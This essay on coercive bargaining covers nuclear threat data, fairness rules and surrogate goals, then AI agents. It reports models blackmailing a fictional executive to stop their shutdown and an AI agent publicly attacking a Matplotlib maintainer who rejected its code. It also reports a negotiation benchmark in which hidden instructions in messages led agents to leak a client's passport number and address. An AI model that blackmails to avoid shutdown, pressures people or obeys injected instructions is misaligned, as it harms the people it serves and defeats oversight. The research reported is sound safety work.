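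Whether extortion succeeds also depends on the rules of the game. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to extort one another but succeed only in games where extortion can be part of an equilibrium, so that the victim cannot do better by resisting. In the other games, attempts at extortion made co-operation collapse. The only harm in all these games is a refusal to co-operate, and a person who will give up 9 cents to punish unfairness might not risk a beating to do it.

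### Threats between states

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that nuclear weapons do not make governments' threats more effective. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book, gives the evidence in more detail.

Their data cover 210 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001. In each case, a state that was not already at war with its target demanded a change and threatened military force if it didn't get one. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand and the threatener did not have to use force.

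| Who made the threat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| States without nuclear weapons | 32% |
| States with nuclear weapons | 20% |
| States with nuclear weapons, against a target without them | 16% |

Nuclear states succeeded only ten times. After adjusting for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimate that having nuclear weapons lowers the chance of success from 41 to 29 per cent. The difference is not statistically significant, so the weapons may not have reduced the chance of success, but there is no sign that they increased it. Nuclear states also backed their demands with a show of force about as often as other states did (78 per cent compared with 74), which counts against the idea that they win by brinkmanship.

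They argue that nuclear weapons can destroy things but are little use for seizing them, and that using them over a limited dispute would do the attacker far more harm than the dispute is worth. In 1968 the United States threatened North Korea over the captured ship *Pueblo*, and in 1979 it threatened Iran over the hostages in its Tehran embassy. Neither target had nuclear weapons, and neither gave in to the threat. Both targets' critical risk must have been very low, so they presumably thought the chance of a nuclear attack was even lower.

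A shop whose threats succeeded 32 per cent of the time would average about 1.6 by making them, compared with 5 from an even split. Governments may still have good reasons to threaten at those odds. They may not have a comfortable settlement to fall back on, and a threat counts as a failure in the data even if the target meets most of the demands. Sechser and Fuhrmann therefore tried a looser definition, under which a threat succeeded if the target met any of the demands and suffered fewer than 100 deaths, and still found that nuclear weapons gave no advantage.

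### The case for nuclear superiority

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig reached a different conclusion. He studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with more of them was more likely to get its way. He argues that the side with the larger arsenal can expect to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it will run greater risks than its opponent.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. Kroenig used a standard database of international crises, but about 85 per cent of those crises contain no coercive threat, by the count cited in *Standoffs*. For example, the database records a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, though the Americans had not threatened the Soviets. It also counts the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, though the coalition had to fight because Iraq had rejected its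 ultimatum.

In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig replied that scholars have long accepted the database and that his result holds up under many statistical checks. Both sides could be right, because nuclear superiority might help a government prevail in a confrontation without making its explicit threats any more effective. Sechser and Fuhrmann's figures are more useful to someone deciding whether to make a threat. Kroenig's question may matter more to someone worried about power, since a state can get its way without threatening anyone.

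### Threats that nobody needs to make

Success rates can also mislead because the threats most likely to work may never be made. Suppose the shop deals with 100 suppliers. Sixty know they could not survive the harm, and accept a share of 3 as soon as the shop asks. The shop threatens the other 40, and 12 give in. A researcher who counted threats would find a success rate of 30 per cent, but the shop got its way with 72 of the 100 suppliers.

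Strong parties may also ask for more. Duck of Minerva published an example in which strong states demand 90 per cent of whatever is in dispute and weak states demand 30 per cent. Both succeed half the time, but the strong states get three times as much from each success.

Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to deal with this problem in three ways:

- They read through the failed threats by nuclear states and found that many asked for things the target could have conceded at little cost to its security. Nuclear states were also less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership, which are usually the hardest to win.
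- They looked at high-stakes and low-stakes disputes separately, and found no consistent nuclear advantage in either.
- They used a statistical model that estimates both whether a state will make a threat and whether the threat will work. The result hardly changed.

These checks make it less likely that selection explains the whole result, but they can't show how many governments gave way before anyone threatened them. A reviewer in H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* also raised the problem that ambitious states and states in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons. These states may face harder opponents for reasons unrelated to the weapons.

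Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb?*, point out that most threats by nuclear states are not threats to use nuclear weapons. They find only ten nuclear threats since 1945 that aimed to compel someone, and count three as plausible successes: the American threat to Japan in 1945, one of two Soviet threats to China in 1969, and the Cuban missile crisis. With so few cases, three out of ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

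Downes and Glaser's more useful contribution is a distinction between threats the target expected and threats that surprised it. A government that enters a crisis knowing what its opponent could do has already accepted the risk, so those still resisting when the threat arrives are likely to be the most determined. The outcome then depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. A surprised target had no chance to back out earlier and must consider the threatener's strength for the first time. Downes and Glaser expect the stronger side to have a real advantage then, as the United States did against Japan.

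### AI models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. Their developers have since replaced all three models. The crises in the games included a race for minerals, a test of an alliance and a threat to overthrow a government.

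On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then chose a public signal of what it intended and, separately, an action. It picked both from a list of 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the two did not have to match. For example, a model could announce a threat and then send only conventional troops. Both sides acted at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the next turn.

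At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war happened three times. The models rarely backed down when an opponent threatened or attacked them.

| What a model did | How often the opponent then de-escalated |
|---|---|
| Any nuclear step, from a warning upwards | 25% of 268 |
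| Used a nuclear weapon | 14% of 28 |
| Made an explicit "if you do this, I will do that" threat | 27% of 285 |

Payne also gives 18 per cent for the middle row elsewhere in the paper, but the rate is low either way. The 27 per cent is not directly comparable with the similar success rates of real governments, because a model counted as de-escalating if it merely became less aggressive, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann's targets had to do everything the threatener asked. No model in any game chose any of the eight options for giving ground. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened about 7 per cent of the time.

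To tell whether the threats had any effect, we would also need to know how often models de-escalated without being threatened. In tests by Smith and colleagues, for example, target agents gave approval 943 times after a threat, but almost always either in their first reply or after the other agent had also argued its case. Some approval messages mentioned the threat, but none gave it as a reason for approving.

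### What the games say about Schelling

Payne concludes that the games support Schelling's ideas about commitment, and the models reasoned in Schelling's terms. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had signalled, which earned it a reputation for reliability. Once the crisis turned nuclear, it went further than it had signalled. Gemini described its own unpredictability as a tool in 29 per cent of its turns, much like Ellsberg's suggestion of appearing irrational. Gemini won a third of its games, while Claude won two-thirds.

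GPT-5.2's results best illustrate the difference between having a weapon and being able to threaten with it. In games without a deadline, it had the larger nuclear arsenal but lost every match against the other two models, which had learned that it would hold back. In games with a deadline, it became willing to use nuclear weapons and won six of eight.

But the games were a poor test of whether commitment makes an opponent yield. When both sides move at once, neither can leave the other with the last clear chance to avoid disaster. The models could also ignore their own signals a moment after sending them, so the signals did not commit them to anything, and experienced opponents had good reason to discount them. This may partly explain why high credibility did not bring restraint. When Claude played a copy of itself, each found the other credible, yet the game reached nuclear use by the fourth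 turn and ended by the seventh.

### Rules that reward escalation

The rules gave the models little reason to back down. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Several scenarios also described retreat as disastrous. In one, three allies would reconsider their alliances at any sign of weakness. Threats to destroy cities didn't count fully until somebody had used a nuclear weapon, so models had a reason to use one to make their threats credible.

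The games also included accidents, in which the simulation replaced a nuclear-level choice with something more aggressive. Each such choice had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of triggering one. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that this rule caused two of the three all-out wars, and that some of the paper's charts count them as the model's own behaviour. Payne says in the text that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but someone who reads only the charts could easily be misled.

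League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game, in which two nuclear states dispute a border. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They began using nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told the side with the new weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms. This suggests that the goal matters more than the model. Something similar happened when Andon Labs told agents that only their bank balance would count. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design explains the different result.

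Another explanation is that the models were trained on too much writing about strategy. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, note that the published literature on nuclear weapons is full of threats and resolve but contains much less about how to accept a defeat or end a war. They also argue that we can't use games between models to predict how human leaders would behave.

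How researchers frame the question also affects whether models answer. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but that all nine models in the study took part when researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Payne's results are therefore good evidence that AI models can reason about coercion, but they don't reliably show how often people or AI models would give in to it.

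### AI threats against people

The best-known AI threats against a person come from simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models from several companies access to the email of a fictional firm. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, and several leading ones did so in most runs.

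The simulation measured only whether a model would make the threat. The executive was a character in the emails, so nobody could decide whether to give in. A real executive might have given in, or he might have told his wife himself and switched the model off.

His situation resembles the surprise cases Downes and Glaser describe. He had given the model access to his email without imagining it might use what it found against him, so he had no earlier chance to protect himself. If surprise helps a threatener, a trusted assistant could be in a stronger position than an openly hostile opponent. This is speculation, since Downes and Glaser's evidence comes from a handful of crises between governments.

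Newer models resort to blackmail much less often in these tests, and Anthropic reports that its recent models almost never do so in the original scenario. Part of the improvement may be real, but the scenario is now famous, so some models may recognise the test. In either case, a falling rate of blackmail shows that models are less willing to make such threats, but it doesn't show whether the threats would work.

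In February 2026 an AI agent put pressure on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing charts. After he rejected code the agent had submitted, it published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice against AI. Shambaugh did not give way, and the project did not accept the code.

This single case is an imperfect test of a threat, because the agent attacked Shambaugh after he had refused, without first warning him what would happen if he did. The attack was more like the shop's punishment of one supplier to make others give in more easily. If such attacks work at all, the effect may appear among other volunteers, who now know what could happen when they reject an agent's code. Nobody has measured whether they have become more likely to accept it.

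## How the threatened side can defend itself

The shop can expect to profit from its threat only if the supplier gives in more than three times out of four. So the supplier can protect itself by becoming less likely to give in, provided the shop knows this before it makes the threat. It is hard to do this without also losing the 10 that the two firms can make by trading.

### Schelling's defences

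Schelling thought the best defence was to act before the threat arrives, because the threatener then has nothing left to prevent. Someone who can't act in time can still commit to acting. For example, before speaking to a driver, a police officer can write the car's number on a ticket he can't erase, which makes it pointless for the driver to threaten him. A time lock on a bank vault likewise makes it pointless to threaten the clerks.

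The supplier could promise to pay another customer a penalty if it ever accepts less than 5 from the shop. Giving in would then be worth 3 minus the penalty. The size of the penalty needed depends on the risk of harm.

| Chance of harm after refusal | Supplier's average payoff from refusing | Penalty that makes refusing the better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.5 | More than 0.5 |
| 50% | 0 | More than 3 |
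| 100% | −5 | More than 8 |

This illustrates Schelling's principle that a bargainer can gain by making one of its own outcomes worse. But if the shop has already committed itself, the penalty only guarantees that the harm will happen.

The supplier can also share the risk with others. If it insures itself against the full loss of 5, it ends up with 0 after the harm, and its critical risk rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The threat still has some force because the supplier would lose the deal, but carrying it out would now leave the supplier no worse off than a refusal to trade.

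Another defence is to be unreachable. A racketeer can't sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and a kidnapper can't collect a ransom if he can't contact the family. Schelling suggested a perhaps impractical law that would immediately confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives so that the kidnapper couldn't reach them. A target can also seem too stubborn or too confused to respond to threats. These defences have to be in place before the threatener commits itself, because after that it can't withdraw the threat, even if the target never receives it or doesn't respond.

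An extortionist often needs an ordinary negotiation to attach the threat to. In Schelling's example of talks about tariffs on cheese and cars, the threatened government can send negotiators who have no authority to discuss any other tariff. It can also give each subject to a separate agent and pay each one only for the result in its own talks. A supplier that negotiates through AI agents could do this easily, because the agent that haggles over prices doesn't need authority to make concessions to protect the supplier's vans. The shop could still try to reach the supplier's owner directly.

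Schelling noticed that the ability to commit can also hurt the defender. If the supplier can bind itself, the shop can threaten to do the harm unless the supplier binds itself now to accept 3. A supplier that could not make binding promises would be safe from that demand.

### Never giving in

The supplier could adopt a policy of never yielding to threats. If the shop believes the policy, it has no reason to make a threat, because doing so can only leave it with −1 or force it to back down. The supplier doesn't have to refuse every time. Refusing slightly more than 25 per cent of the time makes a threat of certain harm unprofitable. For a threat that carries a 25 per cent risk of harm, the supplier has to refuse about 57 per cent of the time.

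A policy of always refusing hurts the supplier if the shop doesn't believe it. Suppose the shop always threatens a supplier that it knows will give in, so that supplier gets 3. With a critical risk of 0.2, a supplier that always refuses does worse than one that gives in if even a quarter of the shops it deals with are too committed, or too badly informed, to be deterred.

Refusal also requires a way to tell threats from hard offers. A shop that can buy elsewhere on terms worth 4 might ask for 7 and intend to leave if refused. If the supplier mistakes this for extortion and refuses, it loses a share of 3 and deters nobody, because the shop would have bought elsewhere anyway. The test for deterrence is whether the shop would still want to do what it says if it knew that the supplier would never yield, which is a separate question from whether the demand is morally a threat.

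This test is hard to apply. The supplier has to know the shop's payoffs, which the shop has an incentive to misrepresent. The shop can also sign a contract beforehand that makes it forfeit money if it doesn't carry out its threat, and a supplier that looked only at the shop's present incentives would then give in. It would be more robust for the supplier to consider why the shop signed the contract as well, but two stubborn parties may judge each other's reasons differently. In the game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other, each can regard the other's refusal to swerve as a threat and drive straight on as a matter of principle.

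A compromise is to refuse unfair demands only some of the time. Suppose the supplier thinks 5 is a fair share for the shop, but the shop demands 7 and will otherwise walk away with nothing. The supplier can accept with a probability just under 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The shop then averages slightly less than 5, so it gains nothing by asking for 7. If the shop asks for only 5.5, the supplier accepts about 91 per cent of the time. Two firms with slightly different ideas of fairness therefore still usually trade, which they would not do if each refused every offer below its own standard.

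### Dividing the gains without rewarding threats

A supplier that refuses unfair demands needs a standard of fairness, and Nash's theory of threats is a poor one. If the shop found a way to do 9 of harm instead of 5 at the same cost, its share under the theory would rise from 7 to 9. An agent whose partners all followed this rule would have good reason to look for ways to do more harm.

The ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction") is an attempt to take away that reward. Imagine that a coin toss decides which firm moves first. The first firm chooses an action, expecting the other to respond in whatever way is best for itself. It can then pay the other to do what makes the total largest instead. It has to pay only enough to match what the other would have got from its selfish response, and it keeps the rest. The firm that moves second can propose a still better plan for both,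 but it must leave the first firm with the amount it could already secure. Each firm's ROSE value is its average over the two orders. With S for the largest total and e for the most each firm can extract by moving first,

A's share = ½ × [S + e(A) − e(B)].

If the firms have nobody else to deal with, either could demand the whole 10 by moving first, so both values of e are 10 and the split is 5/5. If the shop moves first and does the harm, the supplier's best response is worth −5 instead of 0, so it would accept 5 less. But the harm also reduces the firms' combined total by 6, to 4. The shop could then extract only 4 − (−5) = 9, which is less than the 10 it could extract without doing harm. The split therefore stays at 5/5 however much damage the shop can do.

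The method works less well against threats that depend on what the other side does. Suppose another buyer would give the supplier terms worth 3. The shop can now extract only 7 by moving first, and the ROSE split is 3.5 for the shop and 6.5 for the supplier. If the shop threatens to do the harm only if the supplier sells to the other buyer, selling there is worth −2 and the supplier would rather stay with the shop. The shop can again extract 10, and the split returns to 5/5. The shop still gains 1.5 from the threat, but threatening ten times as much harm would gain it no more, because the threat only cancels the supplier's outside option.

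Any formula also needs people to enforce it. A shop that can get 7 by making threats has no reason to settle for 5 unless enough suppliers refuse to give it more.

### The race to commit first

A refusal works best if the supplier announces it before the shop commits to a threat, and a threat works best if the shop commits to it before hearing of the refusal. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit early, when they have had little time to think or to learn about each other.

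The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between AI systems, warns that two such systems could end up like the writers of Schelling's crossed letters. This could happen if each binds a successor, before it can verify what the other has done, to demand 60 per cent of whatever they are dividing. Each could add a clause that cancels its demand if the other has made an incompatible one, but it might leave the clause out for fear that the other would see it and demand more.

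Purely defensive policies can conflict in the same way. One system might commit to punishing anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution gives them, while another does the same with a different formula for fairness. Each would treat a demand that is reasonable by the other's formula as bullying, and they could end up in a damaging fight over a small difference.

It is unclear whether AI systems would be safer if they could inspect each other. Transparency makes accidental conflict easier to avoid. Clifton points out that a country that watches its rival closely is likely to notice if the rival starts to build a doomsday device, and can react before the commitment is complete. But transparency also makes deliberate commitments more useful. In a game of chicken, a driver has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it.

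One reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, accepts that two sides that commit without looking can destroy each other, but doubts that anything forces them to commit so quickly. ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence.) This is partly right, because committing first helps only if the slower side gives way. If a supplier refuses unfair demands at the same rate no matter who committed first, the shop has little reason to hurry. But an AI system would have to work out such a policy before it met its first serious opponent, and an early or badly designed system might not. A compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, during which each side can withdraw, might also help, but without careful rules the parties might race to be the last to decide.

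### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal doesn't try to stop the shop from making threats. It gives the shop something harmless to threaten instead. Suppose the supplier negotiates through an AI agent, and the harm is again a wrecked van. The defence works as follows:

- Before any threat, the supplier makes its agent care as much about the shop burning £1,000 of its own money as about the shop wrecking the van.
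- The shop can now threaten to do either. Both would cost it 1, and the agent is equally likely to give in to both.
- If the agent gives in, the split is 7/3, as before.
- If the agent refuses and the shop carries out its threat, the shop burns its money and the van is unharmed.

| What happens | Shop | Supplier, as its agent counts it | Supplier, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in | 7 | 3 | 3 |
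| Agent refuses, shop gives way | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent refuses, shop burns the money | −1 | −5 | 0 |

Suppose the agent gives in three times out of four and the shop always carries out its threat when the agent refuses. The shop averages 5 whichever threat it makes. The supplier averages 1 if the shop threatens the van and 2.25 if it threatens to burn money. Switching to the second threat gains the supplier 1.25 and loses the shop nothing, which is why the shop might go along with it. Surrogate goals reduce only the damage when extortion fails. A good extorter earns as much as before, so coercive skill is still worth having.

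In this version, the shop has no reason to prefer burning money. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore suggests making the harmless threat slightly cheaper to carry out. For example, the agent might respond to a threat to burn £900 as it would to a threat to wreck the van. This also compensates the shop for the risk that the agent doesn't really have the surrogate goal. The supplier could instead make its agent less willing to give in to threats against the van, but that would leave the supplier worse off if the shop had never heard of surrogate goals and threatened the van anyway.

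The shop also has to believe that the agent has the goal. Otherwise it will expect the agent to ignore a threat to burn money, and will threaten the van instead. A public announcement is unlikely to prove that the agent has the goal, but the supplier might let the shop inspect or test the agent.

The goal benefits both sides only if neither uses it to ask for more. If the shop raises its demand from 7 to 9 and the agent still gives in three times out of four, the supplier averages 0.75, which is less than the 1 it got without the goal. The supplier may also tell its agent to refuse more often once it knows that a failed negotiation will only burn some of the shop's money. The shop would then do better to go back to threatening the van. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the order of decisions may therefore matter. An agent that gets the goal before deciding how firmly to bargain will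 take the burning of money seriously, but a supplier that makes that decision first, knowing the goal will protect it, has no such reason to hold back.

The two sides could also replace a real fight with a simulated one. In the earlier example of two states disputing territory worth 100, war was worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker, after losses of 10 each. As Clifton explains, they could instead let a simulator they both trust decide who gets the territory, with the stronger state keeping its 60 per cent chance of winning. That would be worth 60 to the stronger state and 40 to the weaker. The loser would still have to hand over the territory without fighting, so this works only if the states can bind themselves to accept the result.

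### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Caspar Oesterheld, Maxime Riché, Filip Sondej and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat the two kinds of threat alike. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one scenario, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant in one version and to burn the same amount of its own money in another. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

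They compared four methods:

- A prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, in which they trained the model further on examples of the right responses.
- A three-step procedure. The model first decides whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites this as the equivalent ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version.
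- The same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

Each step of the three-step procedure is a separate conversation. The model that finally responds sees only an ordinary threat, so it can't refuse on the grounds that burning money hurts nobody.

Fine-tuning matched the responses to ordinary threats most closely, the three-step procedure came close behind, and the prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same for all the models tested, but the evidence for fine-tuning comes only from GPT-3.5, which was fine-tuned in April 2024 and is now obsolete. GPT-3.5 also often refused to do the rewriting, which left usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios when it followed the three-step procedure, though that procedure also worked on stronger models.

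A surrogate goal shouldn't affect anything except responses to threats. For example, an agent with a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned shouldn't spend its owner's money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues checked for such side effects with 1,216 further scenarios in which someone might burn money for reasons other than carrying out a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. The prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models could reason first and by more than 10 when they couldn't. The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus noticeably worse at standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions.

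These results show that a developer can give an agent something close to a surrogate goal without much damage to the rest of its behaviour. The experiment did not test whether a threatener would believe in the goal and change its threat, because it had no threatener who could make that choice. The models could also only give in or refuse. If a restaurant owner could answer the rumours with advertisements of his own, it would be much less clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money should be.

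The preliminary tests showed a more basic weakness. Some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to buy pizza, as often as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to write special instructions to get varied and sensible behaviour before they could test anything. Models that give in to pointless threats need help with ordinary threats before they need a surrogate goal.

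### How AI negotiators hold up under pressure

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested how well AI agents protect the people they negotiate for. Its test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, covers refunds, medical bills, rent deposits, private sales and similar disputes. To succeed, an agent must reach an agreement within its instructions, or walk away if no such agreement is possible, while keeping its client's secrets and getting any required approval. The 17 models' success rates ranged from 6 to 75 per cent, and a simple program written with some knowledge of the test succeeded in 92 per cent of cases.

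Each situation appeared in seven versions, which differed in the tactics the other side used. Each change in the table is the difference between the same situations with and without the tactic, and Liu rounded the changes separately.

| What the other side did | Average success | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Co-operated | 38% | – |
| Stonewalled | 29% | −9 |
| Opened with a low offer and conceded slowly | 30% | −7 |
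| Falsely claimed the offer was about to expire | 37% | 0 |
| Invented a legal or company limit | 38% | +1 |
| Asked for private information on a pretext | 35% | −3 |
| Hid an instruction to the agent in a message | 25% | −12 |

False urgency had no effect on average, but stonewalling did, perhaps because the other side really did stop conceding. A company that stonewalled falsely said that its offer was final and that nobody senior could review it. The agents asked for a review anyway in only 56 per cent of these cases. Similarly, the buyer trained to haggle lost more to an unyielding seller than to a threatening one.

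Hidden instructions did the most damage. In one case, a message claimed that an automated compliance check required the client's passport number and home address, and the agent supplied both. Schelling's advice to be unreachable helps here, because an agent can't obey a message it never receives. But an agent has to read the other side's messages to bargain, so somebody would have to filter them.

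Many agents also revealed the information a coercer most needs, the worst terms their client would accept. They did so in 2 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When Liu made the simple program add one sentence disclosing this limit, its share of the available gain fell from 0.70 to zero, because the other side then offered exactly the limit. This fall is a worst case, since Liu programmed the other side to exploit every such slip and notes that today's AI negotiators often fail to do so. Still, if a supplier's agent reveals that it would settle for 3, the shop knows roughly what it can demand.

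None of the tactics was a threat to harm the client, so the test measures resistance to hard bargaining and trickery more than to coercion. Liu also tested only models that anyone can download and run, mostly with extended reasoning switched off. The strongest commercial models might do considerably better.

The results also show that a crude defence can prevent most agreements. A program that never conceded reached agreement in 3 per cent of cases and succeeded in 13 per cent, mostly where walking away was the right choice. Liu then tried to protect one of the weaker models, Qwen3.5-9B. Instructions written for an earlier test of loyalty reduced its breaches, but they also cut its agreements from 59 to 26 per cent of cases and lowered its success rate by 7 percentage points. A software check that blocked unauthorised steps stopped nearly all the unauthorised agreements, but the model still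 revealed its client's limit because the check didn't examine its messages.
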